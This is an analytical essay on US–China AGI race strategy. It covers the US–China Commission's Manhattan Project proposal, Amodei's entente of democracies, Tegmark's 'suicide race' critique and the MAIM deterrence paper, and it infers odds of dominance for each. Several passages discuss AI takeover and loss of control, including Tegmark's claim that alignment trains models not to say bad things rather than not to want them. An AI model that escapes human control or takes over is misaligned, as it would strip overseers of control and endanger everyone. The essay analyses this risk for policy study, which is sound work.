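
The Commission's military evidence is about ordinary AI rather than AGI. The main study, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, looked at almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from April to November 2020 and found 119 that directly involved AI. Of these, 38% were for autonomous vehicles, 17% for intelligence and surveillance, and 4% for command and control. The Commission warns that the data are old and cover only unclassified purchases. It thinks AI could help China find American forces quickly in a war over Taiwan.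 Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga of RAND testified that generative AI could make Chinese influence campaigns cheaper and more convincing. The chapter also gives reasons to doubt how much AI will help China's military, which has no data from recent wars to train on and whose leaders may not trust a machine's advice over their own judgment.

This is decent evidence that AI will matter in a war and that whoever uses it better will have a modest advantage. That advantage would be far from a decisive lead.

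The chapter's boldest claim about dominance is about quantum technology. Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute predicts that the nation with quantum supremacy will "dominate the future of the global system". Yet the Commission recommended federal investment and a supply chain roadmap for quantum technology, not a crash program. Since an expert's prediction of world dominance evidently wasn't enough for the Commission to recommend a Manhattan Project, it should have explained to Congress why AGI was different.

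Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often cause shifts in the global balance of power". This is a fair reading of history, but a much weaker claim than that the first country to reach AGI would dominate. Such a shift can also be brief, as America's four-year nuclear monopoly was.

### Lovely's criticism and the commissioners' defense

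The day the recommendation came out, the journalist Garrison Lovely published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in his newsletter, Obsolete. He accused the Commission of calling for a militarized race to superintelligence on "threadbare evidence".

The chapter confirms what Lovely says about AGI. The Commission shows that China spends heavily on AI and that its government has planned since 2017 to lead the field by 2030, but not that China is racing to build AGI. For example, the "AI+" initiative that China's premier announced in 2024 aims to bring digital technology into traditional industries. The chapter also contains careless mistakes. It credits OpenAI with a model called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and says that generative models "transmit algorithms into text". These mistakes don't affect whether China intends to build AGI, but they suggest that nobody with much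 technical knowledge checked the chapter behind such a large proposal.

Later testimony has mostly strengthened Lovely's case. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers aim to put AI to use, not to achieve AGI. The Commission's own analyst, Luong (2026), found in *Two Loops* that China had gone "all in" on open-source AI. Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, and wide use leads to improvements that attract more users. If the Chinese government expected sole possession of AGI to settle the contest with America, it would probably not let its companies give their models away.

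That evidence is limited, because Chinese companies can pursue AGI even if officials have other priorities, and officials can change their minds. Chan and Luong were writing in 2026, so the Commission can't be blamed for missing their findings. But it should have shown that China was racing to build AGI before recommending that the US race.

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, defended the recommendation to Axios in February 2025. Kuiken's argument would serve as a reply to Lovely, though it wasn't meant as one, because he thinks the US shouldn't wait for better evidence. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time and not to count on the intelligence agencies for a warning.

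Aschenbrenner asks the US to make much the same assumption. It is a sensible precaution, but no evidence could count against it. Good Chinese models would mean that the US must hurry, and so would poor ones, because China may be hiding better models. The same reasoning would justify a crash program in almost any technology with military uses.

Axios also asked about the danger that people lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government, and that there were risks "along the way" to confront. His preference concerns who should own AGI and doesn't address whether anyone could control it. Schriver wasn't worried about the administration's light approach to regulation, and said complacency while China surged ahead would concern him more.

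### Two readings of the recommendation

The Commission may have recommended the project because it thinks the US is likely to win if it funds the race, or because it thinks losing would be so terrible that the US should try even if its chances are poor.

The recommendation alone can't settle which is right, because it depends on how much the program would improve the odds. Suppose the program raises the chance that the US gets to AGI first from p to q. If losing the race is worse than winning it by an amount L, and the program costs C, then leaving aside other dangers the program is worth funding when

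(q − p) × L > C.

If L is 100 times C, any gain of more than one percentage point would justify the program, whether the rise is from 85% to 87% or from 5% to 7%. Commissioners who were almost sure of victory and those who were almost sure of defeat could therefore both vote for it, which may help explain why all 12 did.

For the optimistic reading, the best evidence is the Commission's view that the US leads in chips, computing power and models. Its forecast about chips suggests 55 to 80% for a, or about 0.7. The Commission's wording gives no guide to k or to d, the chance that a surviving lead is decisive, so the values below come from the estimates for *Situational Awareness*. They run from poor security and a lead of months (k = 0.2, d = 0.35) to a well-protected project and a lead of two years (k = 0.7, d = 0.85):

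0.7 × 0.2 × 0.35 ≈ 0.05

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.85 ≈ 0.42

On the optimistic reading, the implied odds of dominance are between 5% and 42%. These numbers are inferences, and the Commission might reject all of them. The 42% figure also assumes security measures that the Commission never asked for.

Kuiken's interview fits the pessimistic reading better. He expects China to surprise him at any moment, so he can't be very sure that the US is ahead. If that lowers *a* to 0.5, the range falls to 3–30%. When asked about control, he also ranks outcomes without estimating the chance of any of them, as people usually do when they talk about insurance.

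The pessimistic reading is more plausible, but a public American race to AGI might persuade China to start its own, a worry that critics also raised about *Situational Awareness*. The reading also assumes that if the US doesn't get AGI first, China will. If Chan is right about what Chinese officials want, it could instead happen that neither government races and AGI comes later or from a company. The more likely that is, the less the US loses by declining to fund a race.

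The odds are harder to infer from this document than from the other three. Neither reading makes dominance more likely than not, and the range from 3% to 42% is too wide to guide policy or to show Congress whether the race was winnable.

### What the government did instead

The Commission soon turned to other priorities. Its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body to bring together the government's tools of economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

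In August 2026 Kuiken, by then vice chair, called a national data strategy the Commission's most important recommendation. The Chinese news site Guancha relayed his remarks from Reuters in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). The Commission had just published a paper arguing that American AI companies have nearly used up the open internet for training, while China gathers data from factories and other businesses that nobody can collect by crawling the web. Such data could give China an edge in robots. On this view, the contest is a long one over industrial data, with no single point at which one side wins. This is a striking view for Kuiken to take, since he had proposed the AGI Manhattan Project.

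USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's bid to control AI "from wafer to weights". Its AI proposals are mostly defensive. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the Commission wants Chinese open-weight models to pass independent security reviews and get time-limited permits before they can be used in critical infrastructure, in national security work or with sensitive personal data. It would also require exporters of advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity that America needs. None of the AI measures in Radio Free Asia's summary is a program to build AGI.

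Some in Congress have the same worry about dependence. In a joint report dated November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the US had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers want. Its first group of recommendations is about building one, which anyone could download, and that is close to the opposite of a secret AGI project.

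In the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, President Trump compared the effort's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. But the mission's purpose is to speed up scientific research, and the order doesn't set AGI as a goal, as the Commission had proposed. The Department of Energy is to combine federal scientific data with the national laboratories' supercomputers, train AI models for science on them, and automate experiments. The program could later become the base for something larger.

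The two initiatives from autumn 2026 have misleading names, since neither is a program to build AGI. The administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for AI of every kind, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, is a set of voluntary commitments. Under it, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, Reuters reported. The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, is a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

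None of these measures amounts to the project the Commission recommended, which would require Congress to fund a program with AGI as its goal and back it with long-term contracts and priority access to supplies. They fall even further short of Aschenbrenner's project, with its merged labs and secret site, though he also counts looser arrangements between companies and the Pentagon as a kind of project, and his dates run to 2028. The Accord gives the government some say over how the labs manage risk, which could generously be counted as an early step, but companies that volunteer for audits still compete with one another and own their models.

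Private investors have meanwhile supplied much of the money that the Commission wanted from Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) describes a surge in AI investment and considers whether the government should own part of the companies to distribute the wealth they create. With so much private capital available, a federal program would improve the odds of reaching AGI first by less than it would have in 2024. Investors have much less reason to pay for defenses against foreign intelligence services, so public money could still make a large difference there, but the Commission's recommendation didn't include such defenses.

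## Amodei's entente of democracies

In October 2024, a month before the Commission asked Congress to fund faster American AI development, Dario Amodei proposed a strategy that relies at least as much on slowing China down as on speeding up. He also asks for less than Aschenbrenner does. In his view, the democracies need a clear advantage when powerful AI arrives, even if only briefly. A brief advantage is easier to get than a decisive lead, but Amodei then has to explain what the democracies would accomplish before it ended.

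### The stick and the carrot

Amodei expects AI to improve health almost by its nature, but he sees no similar reason for it to advance democracy or peace. AI can help both sides in a conflict. If anything, he fears it favors autocrats, because it should be very good at propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when someone creates powerful AI, so they can set the terms on which it enters the world.

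The coalition would start by securing its own supply of chips, scaling up its models quickly, and keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting AI to gain military superiority (the stick), and offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to more and more countries in return for supporting its efforts to promote democracy. As the coalition grew, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition to receive the same benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy.

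Amodei compares the coalition's offer to share AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, the Eisenhower program that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The precedent is awkward because India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The coalition could be more careful by sharing a new cancer drug, for example, but not the AI that designed it.

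The best outcome Amodei describes is an "eternal 1991", in which democracies permanently keep the kind of advantage they had when the Soviet Union collapsed that year and left them without a serious rival. Their actual advantage faded over the next decades.

Amodei suggests two ways a temporary lead could become permanent. Adversaries could accept the bargain and stop competing, so the coalition would no longer have to stay ahead of them. Or the leader could widen its lead by using its AI to build better AI.

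A government that expects to be behind for only two years can refuse the bargain and wait. It would accept only if it thought the coalition could do it lasting harm in those two years, either by attacking or by pulling further ahead. So unless the coalition is willing to use its military superiority, the bargain works only if the lead can grow. In 2024 Amodei gave only modest support to that idea, writing in a footnote that AI would probably help to create more powerful AI, but with a smaller effect than readers might imagine.

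In the essay's one sentence that comes close to a forecast, Amodei writes that the triumph of liberal democracy and political stability is "not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely". On the intelligence agencies' scale, "not likely" means less than 55%. This triumph would require democracies to lead internationally and democracy to win inside each country. Amodei has "some optimism" about democracy winning inside countries if democracies control the best AI. He imagines dissidents everywhere with an AI adviser as skilled as Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Amodei could therefore think an international lead fairly likely and still doubt that democracy will triumph. If "some optimism" means 70%, for example, even odds of a triumph would require democracies to lead about 70% of the time.

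### The RAND paper

In another footnote, Amodei says he takes the name "entente strategy" from the title of a forthcoming paper by RAND, the policy research institute, that lays out roughly the same strategy. No paper with that title seems to have appeared. It would probably have covered questions Amodei skips, such as how long the lead must last and what the coalition does if China refuses its offer.

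RAND has since published two papers that recommend different strategies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the US to concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and state that theirs is not a strategy for winning the race. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* rejects the idea of a sprint to AGI and recommends a "diffusion marathon", in which the US tries to spread AI through its economy. Neither paper retracts the entente, since RAND researchers are free to disagree with one another. But anyone judging the entente has to rely on Amodei's few paragraphs and on what he and Anthropic have written since.

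### From a unipolar world to a contest without a finish line

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap reasoning model that came close to American ones on some tasks, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Days later, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the release made chip controls more important. He thought AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would take millions of chips to build. American companies would "definitely" have those chips. He expected a bipolar world if China got them too, and a unipolar one, "at least temporarily", if it didn't.

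Amodei expects a bipolar world to favor China. He thinks it likely that China, with equally good AI, could put more talent and money into military uses, and that its industrial base could then help it take "a commanding lead on the global stage". He therefore has much more reason to insist on a lead than someone who thinks parity is safe.

Amodei is far less sure that a lead would last. He writes that it is "unclear" whether the unipolar world would endure, but that there is "at least the possibility" of turning a temporary lead into a durable one. The US and its allies "might" then take a long-lasting lead. This is very tentative wording for a forecast. He is firmer about export controls in the same essay, calling well-enforced ones "the only thing" that can keep millions of chips out of China.

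Amodei argues that the controls can work because $10 billion or $100 billion of trade is much harder to conceal than $1 billion. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion, and some of them were probably smuggled. In a *ChinaTalk* interview (Schneider, 2025), he accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years. That didn't trouble him, because he expected the years that matter to be 2026, 2027 or at the latest 2030. The strategy therefore depends on powerful AI arriving before China has a mature chip industry, and it is a worse strategy if AI arrives late.

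By January 2026 Amodei had become more worried about both the technology and the politics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warned of a "runaway advantage", because each generation of AI can help to build the next and the leader may become hard to catch. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2024 footnote. He also wrote that chip controls could delay autocracies by a few years at most, and complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even these. Days earlier, as the US moved to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, he had called such sales "crazy" and compared them to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

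Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published on May 14, 2026, gives the most exact numbers. It puts the best American models "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it says such estimates are uncertain. If the US and its allies act at once, it "may be possible" to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic wants them to stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese companies' access to foreign data centers, tighten the rules on chipmaking equipment, and punish distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A year earlier, Amodei had told Schneider that access to foreign data centers was a less immediate concern, because the US could cut it off at any moment.

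The paper describes two versions of 2028:

| | Scenario one | Scenario two |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Tighter chip controls, less distillation | Loopholes stay open or widen |
| American lead in models | 12 to 24 months and growing | A few months |
| Use of AI | Fast in the democracies | Faster in China, including its military |
| World market | American AI nearly everywhere outside a few autocracies | Cheap Chinese AI strong in poorer countries |
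| Expected result | US deters aggression and gains leverage over Beijing | Democracies have no security advantage from AI |

Scenario two has almost the same gap between American and Chinese models as Anthropic reports for May 2026. It mainly adds two more years of progress and faster Chinese adoption. Anthropic's introduction says China might even overtake America in this scenario, but the scenario itself leaves China a little behind. Neither scenario covers the most ordinary outcome, in which Congress closes some loopholes, the administration sells some chips, and the lead in 2028 is eight or ten months.

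Anthropic also denies that the race has a point at which one side conclusively wins. It expects a continuing contest on four fronts: building the best models, adopting them at home, selling them abroad, and keeping politically stable during the economic upheaval. China could have slightly worse models and still come out ahead by putting them to use faster. This view is sensible, but it undercuts the idea that a short lead in models could decide the race permanently.

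A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei seemed to return to the idea of a decisive lead. He wrote that a nation with powerful AI facing one three years behind "could be" like World War II Marines facing medieval swordsmen. Those armies are more than four centuries apart, so AI would have to speed up military progress about 150-fold to create the same gap in three years. In January he had expected AI to compress a century of science into a decade, a tenfold speedup. At that rate, a three-year lead equals 30 years of progress, about the top of Aschenbrenner's range for the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. The 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's good scenario would equal only 10 to 20 years.

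Three years is also longer than any lead Anthropic forecasts for 2028, and close to the longest lead Amodei thinks chip controls could produce. So the Marines example shows how much he fears falling far behind, but it shows very little about what a 12-month lead would do for the US.

### The odds with and without the policies

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic gives a probability of dominance in these texts, so the values below are inferences from their wording. They cover the same three factors as before: being ahead (a), keeping the lead (k) and the lead being decisive (d).

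| Factor | With the policies | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 (0.8–0.95) | 0.7 (0.5–0.8) |
| k | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) | 0.2 (0.1–0.3) |
| d | 0.34 (0.2–0.5) | 0.1 (0.05–0.2) |
| Chance of dominance | 0.153 | 0.014 |

Both values for a are high because the US stays slightly ahead even in Anthropic's bad scenario. The texts contain too little about sabotage to support a value for k, so k in the table is based on the estimates for *Situational Awareness*, which were 0.2 for labs with security like today's and 0.7 for a government project. Amodei's June proposal would require strong security at the labs and have the government help them against major attackers, so k should fall between those two estimates.

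With the policies, d depends on whether the lead reaches a year. "May be possible" suggests perhaps a 60% chance that it does. "Unclear" suggests, generously, an even chance that a lead of that length becomes decisive. For a shorter lead, the chance is perhaps 10%, since Anthropic calls a gap of a few months neck-and-neck. That gives d = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34.

An outright forecast also needs the chance that the US adopts the policies and enforces them. Amodei's complaint in January and the H200 decision suggest that this is unlikely. On the other side, Anthropic reports that a House committee unanimously passed a bill against distillation and that the White House published a memo on the subject. At 30%, with a range of 20 to 45%, the result is

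0.3 × 0.153 + 0.7 × 0.014 ≈ 0.06.

The implied odds of dominance are therefore about 6%, and between 1% and 18% if every guess shifts in the same direction. That is well below the 24% inferred from Aschenbrenner, who expects the government to step in whether or not anyone persuades it.

Amodei asks for a clear advantage, which falls somewhat short of dominance. Leaving theft aside, the chance of a lead of at least a year when powerful AI arrives is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 with the policies. If it is 0.1 without them, the overall chance, whether or not the policies are adopted, is about 23%. On these figures the policies make a clear advantage about five times as likely, mainly by stopping sales to a rival, which doesn't require anyone to build AI faster. This is the strongest part of Amodei's case, and it holds even if the "eternal 1991" is unattainable.

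### Whose lead it would be

Amodei writes of a coalition, but in Anthropic's good scenario every leading AI lab is in the United States. The allies supply the hardware. The Netherlands makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, Taiwan makes the chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory. The US can't keep this hardware from China without their help, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that no democracy, "not even the United States", can build the world's AI infrastructure alone.

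An American lead thus requires the allies but doesn't guarantee them a share. Most can't build their own alternative. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, and concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come close. The allies will therefore depend on what American companies and officials choose to share. In April 2026, the San Francisco company Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities by itself, only to partners it had selected. People everywhere still benefited when the makers of Firefox used the model to repair their browser.

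There were good safety reasons for that choice, and similar reasons will apply to every dangerous model. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues more generally that a government that thinks advanced AI is a decisive military advantage will guard its best systems from third countries too, because those countries may be easier to spy on or may pass chips to its rival.

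This is a serious problem for the entente. In June, Amodei proposed that members "freely share" chips and chipmaking equipment. An American president who believed his comparison with the Marines and the swordsmen would be reluctant to share them with any country that might let them leak. A stronger case for AI's military advantage is therefore likely to reduce what the United States offers other countries.

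An ally such as Germany or South Korea is less likely to benefit from a clear US lead than the US is to gain one. If the US has a 54% chance of a clear lead with the policies, and would then have a 50% chance of sharing it on terms the ally can accept, the ally's chance of benefiting is 27%. The 50% is only illustrative, but European politics gives little reason to set it higher.

*Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), by the Brussels regulation think tank CERRE, calls a grand strategic agreement on AI between Europe and the US "unfeasible now". The EU has not joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, although Sweden and Greece have. CERRE adds that when Washington acts alone too often, Europeans want to depend on it less. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, calls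 Europe's wariness "a legitimate response to accumulated asymmetry". She considers the limits on the Dutch company ASML's sales to China necessary, but notes that they reduce the revenue that funds its research, which American AI hardware also relies on. Europeans are unlikely to have welcomed the H200 decision, in which Washington eased its own ban while ASML was still giving up sales.

Amodei also sees the United States itself as a danger if it leads in AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he ranks democracies with advanced AI second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among those who might use it to seize power, and notes that safeguards are already eroding in some of them. He would arm democracies "carefully and within limits". In his June essay, he would require coalition members to have safeguards like the ones he proposes for the US, including an end to the government's bulk purchases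 of Americans' data, which current American law allows. Strictly applied, this requirement would exclude the United States from its own coalition until it changed the law.

"Chips for Peace", another plan for a coalition, published by the legal research institute LawAI, asks members to restrain themselves first. They would commit to regulating their own frontier AI and to sharing the benefits of safe systems, especially with countries that would otherwise get none. Their third commitment would be to use export controls to stop outsiders from undercutting the first two. Military superiority isn't among the commitments, which should make the plan easier for a wary ally to join, but it would do less to satisfy someone who fears Chinese drones.

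### Tegmark's suicide race

Max Tegmark responded to the entente proposal in *The Hopium Wars*, published within weeks of Amodei's essay. He argues that the race to AGI is a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either finishes, rather than an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. His reason is that he thinks someone will build AGI before anyone can control it. He adds that Amodei and Aschenbrenner agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over, and "merely disagree in predicting that they will not lose control".

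His evidence is the state of the research. His group at MIT has worked on AI safety since 2017, and he considers it highly unlikely that anyone will find a solution in time if companies keep scaling rapidly. He says most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish an actual plan for controlling AGI.

Whether the race is suicidal depends on the chance of control, c. Suppose that winning with AI under control is worth 1 to a country, that a world where nobody builds AGI is worth 0, and that losing control is worth −10. A country that builds AGI while its rival holds back can expect

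c × 1 − (1 − c) × 10.

This is above zero only if c is greater than 10/11, or about 91%. Below that threshold, neither country should want to build AGI even if the other has promised not to, so an agreement would largely enforce itself. Above it, each is tempted to cheat, which creates a prisoner's dilemma, an outcome RAND has also identified as possible in the race to AGI. Tegmark thinks c is far below the threshold. A commenter on his post put Amodei's own estimate of AI doom at 5 to 25%, which would put c between 75 and 95%, a range that includes the threshold.

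The payoffs are illustrative, and the 0 for holding back assumes that China holds back too. Amodei doubts it would. He wrote in January 2026 that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and he saw no way to enforce a deal. The same commenter suspected that Amodei fears permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. For someone with those fears, holding back while China does not would be worth much less than 0.

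Tegmark answers that a country that understood the danger would stop pursuing AGI for its own sake. He proposes that the US and China each adopt national safety standards, as they have for drugs and aircraft, and go "full steam ahead" with "tool AI", which people can control. Each would bar its companies from AGI until they could show with numbers that it is safe, just as regulators demand a failure rate for a jet engine. The two countries could then press the rest of the world to follow. He thinks this would be worth doing even if it delayed the benefits of AGI by another couple of decades.

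This works only if both governments come to believe that c is low. Schneider asked Amodei in February 2025 how someone who had warned about racing could favor export controls, and his reply is the entente side's best answer to Tegmark. He agreed that a close race is dangerous, because neither country can then afford to slow down. Export controls would hold China back, giving the US more time to be careful. He thought the US would still have to accelerate somewhat, and that the controls would only partly ease the trade-off between speed and care. If "we're two years ahead", he said, perhaps six months of that could go to making AI safe. American companies would all have to slow down together, which a single law could require, but no law binds both the US and China. He conceded that the plan "may be futile".

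Aschenbrenner had used the same two years and six months, but he also wanted America to scale up enormously. By 2026 Amodei had moved further from the "scaling quickly" of his first essay and described the chip controls as a path to "a slight moderation" in AI development. This strategy is much less suicidal than the one Tegmark attacked.

The buffer this reply relies on mostly doesn't exist yet, because a six-month pause could use up all of a lead of "at least several months". If the policies produced a 12-month lead, the pause would take half of it. The US would also have to pass the law that makes its companies slow down together, because a lab that paused alone would fall behind an American competitor long before a Chinese one caught up. And if Tegmark is right that control may take decades, six months is far too short.

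Amodei told Schneider that only compelling evidence of danger to every country could get the two governments to pause. He said that safety advocates who want a pause should make finding that evidence their first task, and that everyone would learn a lot over the next year to year and a half. That period ended in August 2026. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei warned that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the cyber risks already present, but this warning falls short of the evidence he had asked for.

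Amodei did, however, call for binding regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, one of Tegmark's examples. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for several dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a model's release. But Amodei would let a company build a model and release it unless the tests found an unacceptable risk, while Tegmark would not let a company build AGI until the company had shown it could control the AGI.

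## Mutual assured AI malfunction and the bid for dominance that rivals stop

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree with Aschenbrenner that a country with sole possession of superintelligence could probably dominate all others. But they draw the opposite conclusion, that the other great powers have every reason to stop any country from gaining such dominance, and they think those powers could.

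### A threat with or without control

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state that built superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether or not it kept control of the system, because it could use a controlled system against them and an uncontrolled one would endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a reason to intervene either way, and the Center for AI Safety writes in *AI Safety Newsletter #49* that they "would likely threaten or employ preventive sabotage".

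The argument works whatever one thinks of AI safety. Suppose American engineers keep control with probability c, and a controlled superintelligence lets the US dominate China with probability d. If losing control would always endanger China, its chance of ending up in serious danger is

c × d + (1 − c).

With c at 0.9 and d at 0.7, this is 0.73. If c falls to 0.5, it rises to 0.85. These numbers are illustrative, but the result is never lower than d, so China would face the full risk of domination even if control were perfect.

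American promises to use AI peacefully wouldn't help much. In September 2025, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, both of the Center for AI Safety, answered Hendrycks's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, writing that such promises would not reassure Russia. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an op-ed version of the argument in TIME, notes that Vladimir Putin has little chance of getting the technology first. A country in that position has little to lose by sabotaging its rivals' projects.

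*Superintelligence Strategy* mainly aims to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research by themselves instead of helping human researchers. It argues that during a recursion, a lead of a few months could turn into an enormous gap in ability. Ordinary AI progress isn't supposed to provoke an attack.

### From espionage to strikes

The paper's escalation ladder starts with espionage to learn what a rival is building. The next step is covert sabotage, in which an insider or hacker spoils a project so that the finished AI underperforms. The later steps are open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, then physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues call the attacks on AI projects "maiming" and think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

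Escalating slowly gives the other side time to back down. It also suits an attacker who doesn't know which methods will work and has to try the milder ones first.

The paper predicts that states will threaten each other's projects in this way whether or not anyone advises them to. It also recommends that they make the resulting standoff safer by explaining which projects they would attack, building data centers far from cities, and agreeing to inspections. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, Wildeford and Delaney complain that the paper blurs its prediction with its recommendations. A commenter on their article defended the paper but conceded that it could have been clearer.

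The recommendation conflicts with Aschenbrenner's on lab security. He wants labs to reach the highest grade of security as fast as possible. *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney's later review of the debate, lists not pursuing that grade among the policies that someone who prefers MAIM might support. The reasoning is that if spies can enter a lab, a rival can watch it and disable it without missiles.

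### Four strategies and the Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues compare four strategies and recommend the last.

| Strategy | What governments would do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Leave AI developers, chips and models unrestricted | Dangerous AI reaches terrorists and rivals |
| Moratorium | Halt AI development, now or when dangerous abilities appear | Nobody can verify or enforce a voluntary halt |
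| Monopoly | Race to be the only state with superintelligence | Rivals sabotage the project, or its builders lose control |
| Multipolar | Deter bids for monopoly, keep AI from terrorists, and stay competitive | Critics doubt that the deterrence would work |

Aschenbrenner's project and the US–China Commission's are both monopoly strategies. The paper objects that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes rivals will "acquiesce to an enduring imbalance or omnicide" (the death of everyone) when they could act to prevent it. Germany and Japan didn't know enough about the original Manhattan Project to try to stop it, and couldn't have reached its factories. A modern version would need data centers that satellites can see, and the Commission proposed it in a public report.

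The moratorium comes closer to what MAIM's proponents want, since MAIM would also keep states from rushing to superintelligence. Unlike the moratorium's supporters, they think a halt needs a threat behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to hold off a race for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement verified with tools such as location checks on chips and AI-assisted inspections of data centers.

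### Competing without trying to win

Much of the paper's advice to stay competitive concerns ordinary strength, such as AI-enabled weapons and a supply of advanced chips that would survive a Chinese attack on Taiwan, where most of them are made. A country can want both without trying to become the only one with superintelligence, so this advice need not contradict the paper's warning against racing.

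Competitiveness also supports deterrence, because China has no opening to make its own bid for dominance if the US keeps up. The commenter who defended the paper explained that the gap between the two countries' AI is what endangers a rival, however advanced each country's AI is. If the gap were sure to stay small all the way to superintelligence, neither side would have much reason to attack.

But policies that work too well would widen the gap between the US and China, and "Superintelligence Strategy" sets no figure for how wide it may safely become. The paper says that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". Anthropic wants an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. If a lead of that length could be decisive, as Aschenbrenner believes, China would presumably consider it a large disadvantage, and the policies that produced it would help provoke China.

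### The implied odds

The paper's argument depends on two assumptions about the chain from a lead to dominance. The first is that an undisturbed lead has a good chance of being decisive (a high d), since otherwise nobody would risk a war to stop it. The second is that a bid for dominance is unlikely to go undisturbed (a low k), since otherwise a Manhattan Project might be worth trying.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that a state with sole access to superintelligence "would likely have the power to completely dominate its rivals". Intelligence agencies use "likely" to mean 55 to 80%, so 0.7 is a fair central value for d. It may be too high for a decisive lead in the strict sense, because Hendrycks and Khoja say only that such a state "might" undermine nuclear deterrence.

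For k, the paper's wording is stronger than its authors' later wording. In the paper, states "will act to disable threatening AI projects", which sounds nearly certain. In the reply to critics, they would "likely threaten" to do so. A chance of 85% that rivals actually attack lies between the two. The paper also speaks of the "relative ease" of sabotage, so suppose that attacks succeed 85% of the time. The lead then survives sabotage with a probability of

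1 − 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.28.

These values are inferences, and the authors give no numbers. They do show how much of the disagreement with Aschenbrenner comes from one factor. His early government project had implied odds of 51%, which included a 75% chance of withstanding sabotage that nothing in his essay supported. With 28% in its place and everything else unchanged, his odds fall to

0.85 × (0.95 × 0.28) × 0.85 ≈ 0.19.

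The paper's own implied odds are somewhat lower. It doesn't estimate a, the chance that the US is ahead at the critical time, so this calculation uses the 0.7 inferred for the Commission. If the US bids for dominance, its chance of success is 0.7 × 0.28 × 0.7, or about 14%. The range is 3% to 39% if every guess shifts in the same direction. If deterrence works, the US usually won't try. Assuming, for illustration, a one-in-three chance of a bid, the overall chance that the US bids and succeeds is about 5%.

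### Red lines and what spies can see

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr published the first major critique, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, in March 2025. Wildeford and Delaney built on it, and David Abecassis made a related case in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published Abecassis's piece, but the views in it are his own. All of these critics doubt that a state could tell when to attack.

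A nuclear launch is a single event, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem: a country can keep adding chips and automating a little more research without ever taking a step that seems to justify a missile strike. Abecassis adds that a ban on fully automated research would draw the line as late as possible. By then, the systems could be close to decisive, and rivals might have little time to notice and respond. Drawing the line earlier is hard because abilities advance together. A model that is better at programming in general is probably better at AI research too, and even its developers can't predict exactly how good it will be.

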